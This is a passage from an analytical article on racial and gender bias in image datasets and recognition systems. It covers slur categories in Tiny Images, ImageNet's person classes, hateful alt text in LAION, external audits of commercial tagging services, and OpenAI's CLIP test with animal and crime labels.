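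If The Register's description is accurate, this is the most direct link between Black people and monkeys reported in these older datasets. Training on the category would push a network to give pictures of both the same label, and therefore to rely on whatever the pictures had in common. The search engines returned both kinds of picture for one query, presumably because people had written the slur beside both. The comparison could therefore enter the data without anyone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which hosted the dataset, making it. The article does not give the number of monkey pictures, so the strength of the link is unknown.

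The creators took the dataset offline at the end of June 2020, apologised and asked other researchers to delete their copies. They blamed an automated procedure that had relied on WordNet's nouns. Prabhu and Birhane had recommended removing the offensive categories, as ImageNet's team had planned to do, but the creators withdrew everything, saying that there were too many pictures to inspect and that the pictures were too small for people to recognise easily. Deleting the slurs would have been simple, but it would have left any offensive pictures filed under ordinary words.

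Other datasets had drawn on the same dictionary. Prabhu and Birhane found that Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures, contained at least 315 of the 1,593 labels that ImageNet's reviewers had judged unsafe, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy". At one point they mistakenly describe the 1,593 as words that are hard to picture; the reviewers had rejected them as unsafe before testing how easy they were to picture.

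CIFAR-10, a small dataset that many researchers use for quick experiments, took its pictures from Tiny Images, but its makers relabelled them using ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. A network trained on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot return a slur, or even "person", as a label. The Next Web went too far when it concluded that any AI model that used Tiny Images "is learning racism and sexism".

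### A thousand classes, three of them for people

The smaller, 1,000-class version of ImageNet has nearly the same gap. Its makers chose the classes for an annual image-recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Hundreds of the classes are animals, including the gorilla, the chimpanzee and the orangutan, and most of the others are objects. Only three are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A network that must assign one of these classes to every image will label anyone else as an animal, a garment, a tool or some other thing.

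The standard formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities hides how badly the answer fits. If *z*ₖ is the score for class *k*, then

P(*k* | image) = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₁₀₀₀))

The 1,000 probabilities always add up to 1. If a portrait scores 2 for "wig", 1 for "gorilla" and −5 for each of the other 998 classes, the formula gives "wig" a probability of about 44% and "gorilla" about 16%. Subtracting 3 from every score, as if the portrait were a worse match for everything on the list, leaves both percentages unchanged because the formula only compares the classes with each other. A confidence threshold would therefore not reliably catch a portrait that fits none of the classes.

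The network is trained on pictures that include people. Luccioni and Crawford report a later count in which face-detection software and human checkers found 562,626 faces in the dataset's 1,431,093 images, with at least one face in 17% of them. Prabhu and Birhane had earlier used different software and found faces in 83,436 images, or about 6%. Only a few thousand pictures can belong to the three classes for people, so most pictures with faces must have a label for something else.

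Prabhu and Birhane's software classified most of the people in the clothing classes "miniskirt", "bikini" and "brassiere" as women. "Miniskirt" is a correct label for the garment, but training on thousands of these pictures rewards a network for naming it and never for recording that a woman is present.

Yang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Stock and Cisse in which networks trained on this version made mistakes consistent with racial stereotypes, even though it leaves out classes for people. The people in the pictures can affect what a network associates with each object even when no label refers to them.

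Developers can quickly delete slurs from a label list, but if they delete every label for people, the system can only choose among animals and objects. To tag ordinary photographs, it also needs plain labels such as "person", and enough varied training pictures of people to choose those labels over "gorilla" or "wig".

### Alt text in place of a word list

Models such as CLIP learn from text written for individual pictures, so their training data has no list of labels that a reviewer could read. OpenAI has kept CLIP's dataset private. The closest public equivalent is LAION-400M, a 2021 dataset of about 400 million images and their alt texts taken from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

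LAION used CLIP to discard image-text pairs in which the text did not match the picture. It computed the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text, a measure of how nearly they point in the same direction, and dropped pairs below 0.3. This filter removes a recipe attached to a photo of a car, but not an insult that CLIP already associates with the kind of face in the picture.

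Birhane and colleagues illustrate how a filter could let a bias back into the training data. They used a model trained on LAION-2B-en, a larger dataset of about 2.3 billion pairs whose makers had lowered the cutoff to 0.28, to score how well photographs of four Black people matched the phrase "A photo of a criminal". All four scored above that cutoff, so this model would have accepted the phrase as a caption if it had been the filter. LAION's makers filtered with a different model, so the example does not show that this happened.

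Birhane and colleagues also estimated how much of the alt text was hateful. They took 100,000 texts from each of the datasets' 160 files and ran all 16 million through Pysentimiento, a language model that rates text as hateful, targeted or aggressive. It flagged 0.298% of the sample from LAION-400M and 0.344% of the sample from LAION-2B-en. A rate of 0.3% would amount to about 1.2 million texts in 400 million pairs. The estimate is rough. Birhane and colleagues warn against extrapolating from samples of linked web pages, and Pysentimiento gave a joke about someone's ugly trousers a 40% probability of being hateful.

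For dehumanizing labels, the bigger weakness is that Pysentimiento analyzes only the text, not the picture. It would be unlikely to flag the single word "gorilla" under a photograph of a Black man, but it could easily flag a crude joke about a real gorilla.

The best-known evidence on this point comes from Birhane and colleagues, who write that they found depictions of Black people as apes in the LAION datasets. They point to six images with "gorilla" in the alt text that Pysentimiento had flagged as hateful. Their appendix lists the web address and alt text of each, and these don't support the description very well. One picture comes from a stock-photo page for a female gorilla with her baby, to which someone had attached a pornographic caption. Two others are from pornographic sites, and another two are internet jokes. The last is a photograph from a restaurant in Washington with dozens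 of political tags, including "gorilla", "donaldtrump" and "michelleobama".

None of the six alt texts describes its subject as Black. The tags on the restaurant picture may well be racist, given how often people have aimed this insult at Michelle Obama, but they are a list of words that doesn't show what each one refers to. The six images show that people use "gorilla" in abusive and sexual ways in web text, and that LAION's filter let some of this text through. They are not good evidence that LAION's captions label Black people as gorillas, although that may be true. Finding out would require searching for every alt text that contains the word and checking who is in each picture.

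### Finding the people in LAION

A search of that kind has become more practical since Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, located the people in the dataset. They ran a detection program on the roughly 376 million image-text pairs they could download and got 276,824,258 boxes, each meant to contain one person. Removing boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high left 199,931,986, in about 108 million images. A person who checked 200 of the images found all the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10%, the program had boxed something that was not a human being.

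To label so many boxes by perceived gender and race, Girrbach and colleagues first had three vision-language models label samples of a few million. They used the pictures on which the models agreed to train faster classifiers for the rest. On 648 test images, the race classifier agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.638 against 0.654, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The labels describe how someone looks to others, which may not be how they identify. More than half of the boxes got no racial label because the picture was too unclear. About 28% were labelled White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group.

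Girrbach and colleagues then collected every image whose alt text included one of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the dataset. A group that made up 10% of the dataset and 15% of these images would be over-represented by 50%. Black people were over-represented by 51%, Middle Eastern people by 206%, and men by 57%. White and East Asian people were both under-represented by 22%.

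Many of these captions may be accurate. A word like "murder" can appear beside a picture of a victim, a detective or an actor, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. Training on these image-caption pairs also does little to distinguish them, because alt text describes a whole picture and seldom specifies which person a word refers to. The skew could therefore encourage the kind of association that Birhane and colleagues found between Black faces and "criminal", even if few of the captions describe anyone as a criminal.

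Girrbach and colleagues did not run the same comparison with animal words. They did look for topics associated with each group, and found, for example, basketball and "assault/injury" for Black men and ice hockey for White men. Apes do not appear in their summary for any group. However, they drew the topics from new descriptions written by a captioning model, not from the original alt text, so alt text that called someone an ape would not have affected the result.

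### How much of a model's bias the data predicts

To see whether skewed data leads to skewed models, Girrbach and colleagues compared the two for more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word they took the LAION images that had it in their alt text and showed only men or only women, and calculated the proportion that showed women. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated the word with pictures of women (*F*) as opposed to men (*M*):

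*d*(*c*) = [mean similarity of *c* to *F* − mean similarity of *c* to *M*] / standard deviation of similarity over all the pictures

Here *c* is the word, and a positive *d*(*c*) means that the model links it more closely with women. When the model's association is plotted against the proportion of women in the data, the words lie fairly close to a straight line. They would all lie on it if the proportion fully determined the association. In one model, the line accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words, depending on which set of test pictures Girrbach and colleagues used. Two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, were trained on a related LAION dataset rather than LAION-400M itself, but the figures were similar, at 64% and 63%.

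This is some of the best evidence that bias in data passes into models, but the 60–70% figure covers only gender. Girrbach and colleagues also analyzed race, and the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White. The figure measures how well the data predicts differences between words in existing models, so it does not mean that balancing the captions would remove 60–70% of a model's gender bias. To measure the effect of changing the data, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the suspect captions and once without them.

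Captions often use "sailor" for people, so it makes sense to count the proportion of women among sailors, but nearly all uses of "gorilla" presumably refer to the animal. A few hundred abusive captions calling people gorillas might have no detectable effect among thousands of ordinary ones, or they might matter a great deal if a model had seen few other pictures of the people in them. The gender results don't show which is more likely.

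A model might learn to confuse Black people with gorillas even if every caption in its training data is correct, because the data might contain too few photos of Black people. Former employees blamed such a shortage for Google's error. An auditor who searched the dataset for abusive captions would not find this problem.

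## Tests of commercial tagging services from outside

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller companies sell image recognition as an online service. A developer's program sends a picture to the service and gets back a list of tags. The companies do not publish the training data or the full list of possible tags, but researchers can still audit a service by sending it pictures of people whose race and gender they know and comparing the tags returned for different groups.

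Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, compared the tags that each service returned for men and women of different races, and compared the services with each other. Both comparisons are needed because a service that never tagged anyone as a person would treat every group equally, and only a comparison with other services would reveal the fault.

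Auditors know how the service tagged every picture, so they can calculate an error rate for each group, which isn't possible from the cases in the news.

### The Chicago Face Database

Kyriakou and colleagues used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists created for research on subjects such as stereotyping and prejudice. Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink (2015) introduced it in *The Chicago face database* with photographs of 158 Black and White people. The second version has 307 women and 290 men with neutral expressions. Of these 597 people, 197 are Black, 183 White, 109 Asian and 108 Latino. They all wear the same grey T-shirt and face the camera in front of the same plain background. They stated their own race and gender, so an auditor doesn't have to guess either from a face.

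If a service tags Black and White people differently in these uniform portraits, the cause can't be a dark concert hall or different clothes, which were possible explanations in the news reports. The cause could still be hair, as well as skin or facial features, since the sitters kept their own hairstyles.

Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) had no such set for *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*. They tested services from Amazon and Clarifai on 200 photographs of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. The services mistook adults with Down syndrome for children more often than they did other adults. Both correctly identified the gender of 85% of males with the syndrome, compared with 94% (Amazon) and 97% (Clarifai) of the other males. Some of the difference may come from the photographs, because those of people with Down syndrome came from web searches and stock-photo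 sites, while the others were among the best pictures in an existing dataset of famous people.

The uniformity limits what the test can show, because a well-lit portrait of someone facing the camera is about the easiest picture of a person that a service will receive. A service that passes might still fail on a dim snapshot or a picture of someone bending over to do housework. The database also has no one listed as mixed-race or non-binary. And 597 pictures are too few to catch rare errors. A mistake that affects one portrait in 10,000 has only about a 6% chance of appearing even once, so a clean result would provide almost no evidence about whether a service occasionally calls someone a gorilla.

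### Portraits without a word for a person

In October 2018 the same research group sent the 597 portraits to six services: Amazon Rekognition, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, Imagga, Microsoft Computer Vision and IBM's Watson Visual Recognition. Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues then looked for "humanness tags", which indicate that a picture contains a person (*Person, Human, Neither*, 2021). They chose these tags by hand from each service's results: "person", "human", "people" and Watson's "people (face)".

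Amazon tagged every portrait as both "person" and "human", and Microsoft tagged every portrait as "person". Watson left out this kind of tag for one portrait, Imagga for eight and Clarifai for 12. Google left it out for 492 of the 597 people (82%), and tagged 85 of the others "person" and 20 "human".

| Group | Portraits | No humanness tag: Google | Clarifai | Imagga | Watson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
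| Asian women | 57 | 56 (98%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian men | 52 | 40 (77%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women | 104 | 91 (88%) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Black men | 93 | 68 (73%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latina women | 56 | 56 (100%) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Latino men | 52 | 31 (60%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White women | 90 | 86 (96%) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| White men | 93 | 64 (69%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 597 | 492 (82%) | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Barlas and colleagues conclude that women and Black people were more likely to receive no humanness tag, and that Black women had the highest error rates. The counts clearly support the conclusion about women. Google left out the tag for 94% of women and 70% of men, and the gap appears in all four racial groups. Imagga left it out for eight people, all of them women.

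The conclusion about Black women holds for only some of the services. Imagga omitted the tag from about 5% of their portraits, its highest rate for any group, and Watson's only omission was on a portrait of a Black woman. Together, these two results involve only six pictures. Clarifai's omission rate was highest for White women. Google omitted the tag from more portraits of Black women than of any other group, but the database contains more Black women, and Google's omission rate for them was the lowest for any group of women. For men and women combined, Google omitted the tag from 81% of portraits of Black people and 82% of portraits of White people.

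A racial difference does appear in the ten portraits to which Google gave neither a humanness tag nor the tag "face". All ten showed Black people, nine of them women. If race had made no difference, the chance that all ten would show Black people would be about one in 76,000. The pattern is too strong to dismiss as luck, though it deserves some scepticism because it was found by looking through a table.

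Clarifai tagged two portraits "no person", one of a Black woman and one of a Black man. That both people were Black is much weaker evidence, since two portraits picked at random would both show Black people about 11% of the time. The totals imply that Clarifai also tagged both portraits "people", contradicting its own tag.

The difference between women and men also appears in less uniform pictures. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, tested Google's service on official portraits of members of the US Congress and on pictures they had posted on Twitter. The service failed to recognise women in 74% of the pictures showing them and men in 55%, according to Biometric Update's *For image recognition systems the world still looks like daddy knows best*. In shorter tests, Microsoft's and Amazon's services also recognised women less often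 than men.

### Whether an omission dehumanizes anyone

Barlas and colleagues start from psychologists' work on people who explicitly deny that someone is human, and ask whether misused tags could repeat that denial automatically. The tag "no person" on a portrait comes close to such a denial. The linguist Bender (2024) draws on a definition by which people are dehumanized when others depict, regard or treat them as "not human or less human". Most of the omissions are harder to classify, because a list of tags that leaves out "person" does not necessarily depict its subject as anything else.

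Google gave 482 of the 492 portraits the tag "face". For one White woman, it returned "face", "eyebrow", "chin", "cheek", "head", "forehead", "neck", "jaw", "portrait" and "ear". These tags are accurate and make it clear that the picture shows a human being, although a list made up mostly of body parts is an unpleasant way to describe someone. Barlas and colleagues worried instead that companies might have made it easier to find faces, and so to watch people, than to recognise them as human.

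Google's high figure may be due to a limit on the number of tags returned. Each of the four examples of Google's output that the research group printed in its 2019 papers has exactly ten tags. If the service returned only its ten highest-scoring tags, it could have left out "person" even when that tag had a very high score, because tags such as "eyebrow" and "jaw" scored higher. This could also explain part of the difference between women and men, if women's portraits scored highly for more tags about their features.

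The definition of a humanness tag also affects the results, because it excludes words such as "man" and "girl". Kyriakou and colleagues found that Google's tags implied a gender for 158 of the same portraits. Only 105 portraits had a humanness tag, so at least 53 of the 492 without one must have had a gendered tag. Imagga tagged one Black woman "man", "male" and "handsome" but not "person". These tags got her gender wrong but still described her as human. Counting such words as humanness tags would reduce the number of omissions, but it would probably widen Google's gap between the sexes, because 148 of the 158 portraits had tags that implied a man.

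Even if every tag is correct, the choice of tags can be biased. Schwemmer and colleagues give the example of a service that returns "suit" more often for men than for women when both wear suits equally often. The same reasoning applies to "person". If an archive had used Google's tags from 2018 to index these portraits, a search for "person" or "human" would have found 30% of the men and 6% of the women. Someone looking at only one woman's tags would see little wrong with them.

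People also leave out the word "person". For *Social B(eye)as*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019) paid online workers in India and the United States to describe the same portraits. Three workers from each country wrote ten words or short phrases for each picture. For one Asian woman, an Indian worker's list began with "woman" and an American's with "pretty girl". Neither list included "person" or "human", which "woman" and "girl" already imply. Google's ten tags for her included no word for a human being.

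The workers had already answered an attention-check question, "Are there any humans in the image?" This may have made "person" seem even less worth writing, or reminded them to mention the woman. The comparison therefore cannot show exactly how often people would leave out every word for a person without this prompt. The raw tags are public, though, so another researcher could count the omissions in this experiment.

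The workers used about 1,600 different tags in each country, while each service used between 32 and 95. Indian workers used 135 different tags for race, ethnicity, nationality or religion and Americans used 86, while the six services together used only one, Clarifai's "multicultural". The workers also wrote seven different tags that the researchers considered unambiguously racist or sexist, and the services returned none for these portraits. Some of the services' tags were odd, such as Microsoft's "donut" for the Asian woman.

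### Altered pictures and animal tags

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, tested services by changing the skin colour within a picture. *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (Kayser-Bril, April 2020) reported that Google's service had labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun", but a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". Because these were different photographs, the hand or the angle might have affected the labels. AlgorithmWatch then put a light-coloured overlay on a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, and Google's label changed from "gun" to "tool".

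The overlay makes this a better experiment than a comparison of two people, because the hand, the thermometer and the background stay the same. It is good evidence that colour changed the label in that picture, but one picture cannot give an error rate, and an overlay also changes the contrast between the hand and the object. "Gun" is not a dehumanizing label here, since it refers to the object in the hand, but it wrongly implies that the person is armed.

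Google apologised and said it would require more confidence before returning a label for a firearm. Its product strategy director, Tracy Frey, said the mistake had occurred "across a range of skin tones" and the company had found no evidence of systemic bias. Both statements could be true of Google's own tests without contradicting AlgorithmWatch's result, because a service can mistake thermometers for guns in hands of every skin tone and still do so more readily in some pictures of dark-skinned hands.

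A later AlgorithmWatch test dealt with animal labels directly. Roy A., a Berlin lawyer who campaigns against discrimination, had noticed that his iPhone 8 filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". AlgorithmWatch slightly altered one of these pictures, a cartoon, and compared the two versions. Apple's software labelled both "People", but added "Animal" only to the version whose characters had darker skin. Google's service labelled only the darker version "Mammal". In most of the other cartoons AlgorithmWatch tried, a dark overlay on the character's skin was enough to make Google's service label the character as an animal.

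Cartoons are an imperfect test of how a service treats photographs, because many cartoon animals are brown and walk upright. A network might associate brown cartoon characters with animals without making the same mistake about real people. Apple's labels were also generally erratic, and a white AlgorithmWatch employee said her children had appeared under "Animal". Google's Frey nevertheless called the result "unacceptable" and said several teams were investigating. Apple did not reply.

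*FairTest* (2015) found a similar pattern earlier, when it ran a freely available tagger on 1,405 photographs of Black people and 1,243 of White people. Black people received the tag "person" less often and "cattle" more often, although none of the pictures tagged "cattle" contained farm animals. The tagger gave every picture five tags from a list of only 200, so it had to include some poor matches. That may explain why "cattle" appeared at all, but not why it appeared more often for Black people. The pictures came from ImageNet and were not uniform, so differences in setting could account for some of the gap.

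### Changes since the tests

Google stopped returning gendered labels in February 2020 and said it would use neutral ones such as "person" instead. For *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues sent the same portraits to the services again in August 2021. Google no longer returned gendered tags, but it also gave none of the 597 people the tag "person", which it had given to 85 of them three years earlier.

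Google's new tags included "human body" and "mammal". Every person is a mammal, but AlgorithmWatch had found that a Google Images search for the word returned only animals. Google now applied the tag to photographs of real people as well as to cartoons. Barlas and colleagues list the tag without saying which groups received it, so readers cannot use their rerun to confirm that Google applied it more often to people with dark skin.

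In 2021, Clarifai did not tag any of the portraits "no person". It may have removed the tag, or its network may have stopped producing it for these pictures. IBM had closed Watson's image service to new customers and planned to shut it down at the end of the year, so the researchers tested only the other five services.

Outside tests also depend on companies keeping their services open to testers. In 2021, reporters investigating how image services rate pictures of women's bodies for The Guardian (2023) could test Microsoft's service by dragging a photograph onto a public web page. After they asked the company about the results, the upload button disappeared, and testers had to create an account and write code.

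Amazon, Google and Microsoft were still selling image recognition in June 2026, when Dilmegani tested their services on 100 images (*Top Image Recognition Tools Compared*, 2026). The test measured how well the services located five classes of object, not which labels they gave people. Researchers still use the Chicago portraits, including to test open models, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the humanness test on commercial services since August 2021. Google's figure of 492 describes its service in 2018, and the service's current rate is unknown.

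Researchers still rely on these services. *Invisible in Search?* (2025) used Amazon Rekognition to estimate the gender, age and emotions of people in Google's image results for Holocaust victims, citing earlier evidence that Rekognition identified gender about as well as human coders. Such evidence can go out of date quickly. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of women to whom Rekognition's general tagger gave mainly feminine tags fell from 87% to 43%.

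## OpenAI's test of CLIP with animal labels

Testers of a commercial tagging service are limited to the tags the company offers, but with CLIP they can add "gorilla" to the possible labels and see whose photographs receive it. OpenAI's researchers did this in 2021 and found that CLIP gave animal labels to Black people's faces more often than to those of any other group. Knowing how CLIP picks a label helps in judging how much of this result comes from the model and how much from the list of labels.

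### How CLIP chooses between phrases

Let **v** be CLIP's vector for a photograph and **t**ₖ its vector for a candidate phrase, such as "a photo of a white man". The program computes their cosine similarity:

*s*ₖ = (**v** · **t**ₖ) / (|**v**| |**t**ₖ|)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In practice even a fitting caption often scores only about 0.3, and the leading candidates for a picture may differ by a hundredth or less. To spread them out, the program multiplies each similarity by about 100, a factor that CLIP learned during training. It then applies the formula that ImageNet classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities:

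P(*k* | image) = exp(100*s*ₖ) / (exp(100*s*₁) + exp(100*s*₂) + … + exp(100*s*ₙ))

Suppose a photograph of a small boy has a similarity of 0.215 with "white man" and 0.220 with "animal", and the tester offers no other labels. Multiplied by 100, these similarities give scores of 21.5 and 22.0. The difference of 0.5 makes "animal" exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as probable as "white man", so "animal" gets a probability of 62% and the program returns it. If the tester adds "child", which has a similarity of 0.245, "child" gets 88% and "animal" drops to about 7%. The program now correctly returns "child", although the photograph's similarity to "animal" hasn't changed.

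Adding "none of these" would not let CLIP reject the whole list, because CLIP would treat it as one more caption and measure how well it matched the picture.

### Ten thousand faces and 21 labels

The photographs in OpenAI's test came from FairFace, a dataset that Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built because most collections of faces consisted largely of White people. They gathered 108,501 pictures, mostly from Flickr, and balanced them across seven race groups. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the race, gender and age of each face, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed. If all three disagreed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded it if those three also disagreed.

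In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), OpenAI's researchers had a large version of the model, ViT-L/14, classify 10,000 of these pictures. They started with 14 labels that combined the seven race groups with the two genders, then added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP chose a non-human label for 4.9% of the pictures (confidence interval 4.6% to 5.4%).

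| FairFace group | Non-human label | Crime label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If the seven groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,430 pictures, and CLIP gave non-human labels to about 200 Black people, 80 White people and no East Asian people. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The confidence interval for the rate among Black people runs from 12.6% to 16.4%, well above the rate for any other group.

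The crime labels, by contrast, were applied most often to White and Indian people. Black and White people received the seven offensive labels at almost the same overall rate, but nearly half of those applied to Black people were non-human, compared with fewer than a fifth of those applied to White people.

The list of labels may partly explain the high crime figure for White people. "Thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person" were the only labels for human beings that did not name a race. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises research by Wolfe and Caliskan in which CLIP applied the label "person" more often to White and male faces, while marking the race or gender of others. If CLIP associates words for people with White faces unless the words name another race, it could have applied "suspicious person" to White faces for that reason alone. That would not explain why it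 gave so many Black people non-human labels.

The published figures combine the four non-human labels, which is unfortunate because calling a Black person a "gorilla" has a history that calling them an "animal" does not have to the same degree. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) cites OpenAI's researchers for the claim that CLIP misclassified Black faces as "gorilla". CLIP probably did so in some cases, but the combined figure of 14.4% doesn't show how many.

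### What the word "child" changed

CLIP gave offensive labels to children and teenagers more often than to adults. It gave crime labels to about 18% of people aged 0 to 20, compared with about 12% of those aged 20 to 60. OpenAI's January 2021 announcement of the model, *CLIP*, gives a combined rate of 32.3% for crime and non-human labels in the youngest group. That leaves about 14% for the non-human labels, nearly three times the rate for the whole test.

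Every race-and-gender label on the list described a man or a woman, so none suited a baby. OpenAI's researchers therefore repeated the test with "child" added as a label. The table shows the percentage of people in each age group who received a crime or non-human label.

| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
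| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the label "child" removed about nine-tenths of the errors on children under 10. It removed half of the errors on teenagers, many of whom look too old for the label, and hardly any on adults. Most of the errors on children under 10 therefore came from a missing label. The errors on adults need another explanation, since the list already had a label for the race and gender of every adult in the test.

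*Evaluating CLIP* puts the rate of crime labels for people over 70 at 0%, so nearly all of their 10.4% must have been non-human labels. Adding the labels "old man" and "old woman" might have lowered that figure, as adding "child" did for children, but FairFace probably has too few people that age to support much of a conclusion.

Because young people received so many non-human labels, a group with more children in its photographs would have had a higher rate. Age could therefore explain part of the gap between Black people and others, but not the whole 14.4% rate for Black people. About 14% of people under 20 received a non-human label, so nearly every Black person in the test would have had to be under 20 for age alone to produce that rate. OpenAI's researchers published the effect of adding the label "child" by age but not by race, so it is unknown whether this narrowed the gap.

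"Person" is another obvious label to add because it suits people of any age, but it may not help everyone equally. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, tested CLIP on 18,000 computer-generated faces from an existing dataset. Other researchers had built the dataset from 100 faces, making six versions of each (an Asian, a Black and a White man and woman) while keeping the clothing, background and facial proportions as similar as they could. The phrase "a photo of a person" matched the Black men significantly less well than any other group, and the Asian women significantly better. If real photographs follow this pattern, "person" would be least likely to outscore "gorilla" for Black men.

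Wolfe and Caliskan found that, for White and male faces, CLIP ranks "person" above labels that name a race or gender. This can be true even though Asian women's faces have a high similarity to "person", because those faces could match "Asian woman" even better.

### Whether the list created the error

A sceptic can object that OpenAI's researchers manufactured the result. They gave CLIP photographs that contained only people, put three species of ape on the list of labels and gave it no way to decline. Nobody sorting portraits would use such a list. The test with "child" supports the objection, because it shows that a better list can remove much of the error. *Evaluating CLIP* warns that the results of such tests can change with the choice of classes and their wording. OpenAI's *Model Card*, which accompanies the released model, adds that the disparities between groups can change as well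 as the overall rate.

CLIP had the same list of labels for everyone, which is the usual argument against blaming the list alone for the errors. If the list alone had caused them, they should have fallen on all groups about equally, but CLIP never chose "gorilla" or any other non-human label for East Asian faces. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because the same list can suit some people better than others. The list had no word for children, and they received the worst labels as a result. A less visible mismatch might have affected Black adults, for example if CLIP associates the caption "a photo of a black man" with particular kinds of picture. But the list included labels for Black men and women in the same form as everybody else's, so any mismatch would have to come from what CLIP had learned about those words and faces.

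It is not unusual for a label list to include both animals and people. Google Photos needed labels for both because its users photograph both. Hugging Face, the website that distributes CLIP, shows new users how to run the model with an example that offers the labels "animals", "humans" and "landscape". OpenAI considers any deployed use of the model out of scope, whether commercial or not, and recommends thorough testing with a fixed list of classes even for experimental image search. Hugging Face counted 6.4 million downloads of the ViT-L/14 version in one month in 2026. One program may download the model many times, so the number of users is unknown, but many people are evidently writing label lists that OpenAI has never tested.

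In March 2021 OpenAI published a study of individual neurons, the small units whose combined activity makes up the network's response to an image. The researchers looked at which pictures most strongly activated each neuron in RN50x4, another version of CLIP, a method that doesn't depend on a list of labels. Neuron 1257 responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compared this to earlier photo-tagging incidents that it considered unacceptable.

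The neuron's link between people and gorillas did not depend on a supplied "gorilla" label, so it must have been in the network before any tester wrote one. One neuron is still limited evidence, because a network combines thousands of them and others may separate people from gorillas perfectly well. The neuron might also respond to something as simple as dark colouring around a face, in which case the link would be visual and not learned from insults in captions. Either way, it would make the network treat the two kinds of picture as more similar, which could make it more likely to choose "gorilla" when the lighting is poor or the right label is missing.

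The 4.9% rate applies to one list of 21 labels, so it doesn't estimate how often a product built on CLIP would call someone an animal. The gap in rates between Black people and other groups is better evidence about the model, though its size also depends on the list.

### The faces and their race labels

Paid annotators assigned FairFace's race labels based on how people looked. Al Sahili and colleagues mistakenly describe the labels as self-identified. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) avoids this mistake by using "black-annotated" instead of "Black" to remind readers that other people assigned the labels. Perceived race has an advantage for this test because CLIP also classifies people only by their appearance. But the results can't be read as rates for people who consider themselves Black or White.

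*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) examined how consistent racial labels are. Khan and Fu trained one network on each of four face datasets and measured how closely the networks agreed about the same pictures, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For FairFace's pictures, agreement was highest for faces labelled Black (0.67) and lowest for those labelled White (0.44). Random labelling errors would tend to make the groups' results look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the gap in OpenAI's test and may have made it look smaller.

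Khan and Fu suspected that agreement about Black faces was high because the datasets reflected a narrow idea of who looks Black. When they collected new pictures, the four networks' race labels agreed closely for people from Gambia (0.89) but much less for Ethiopians (0.58). CLIP's rate of 14.4% may therefore describe people who fit that narrow idea, and the rate for other Black people could be higher or lower.

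Some of the gap in OpenAI's test may also come from differences between the photographs that have nothing to do with race. They are ordinary snapshots, some with faces only 50 pixels wide, and nobody controlled the light, pose or expression. Kärkkäinen and Joo stopped taking pictures from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces from those countries, so the racial groups probably differ in where their photographs were taken and with what cameras. Hausladen and colleagues found that changing the lighting on a generated face altered CLIP's response about as much as changing its age, and that a smile altered it more. They tested words such as "friendly" rather than names of animals, but lighting could plausibly affect animal labels too.

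CLIP may have been trained on some of the FairFace photos, because its training data included pictures from YFCC100M, the Flickr collection from which most of FairFace comes. This could have made those faces easier or harder to classify, depending on the text that Flickr users had posted with the photos.

### The missing wording

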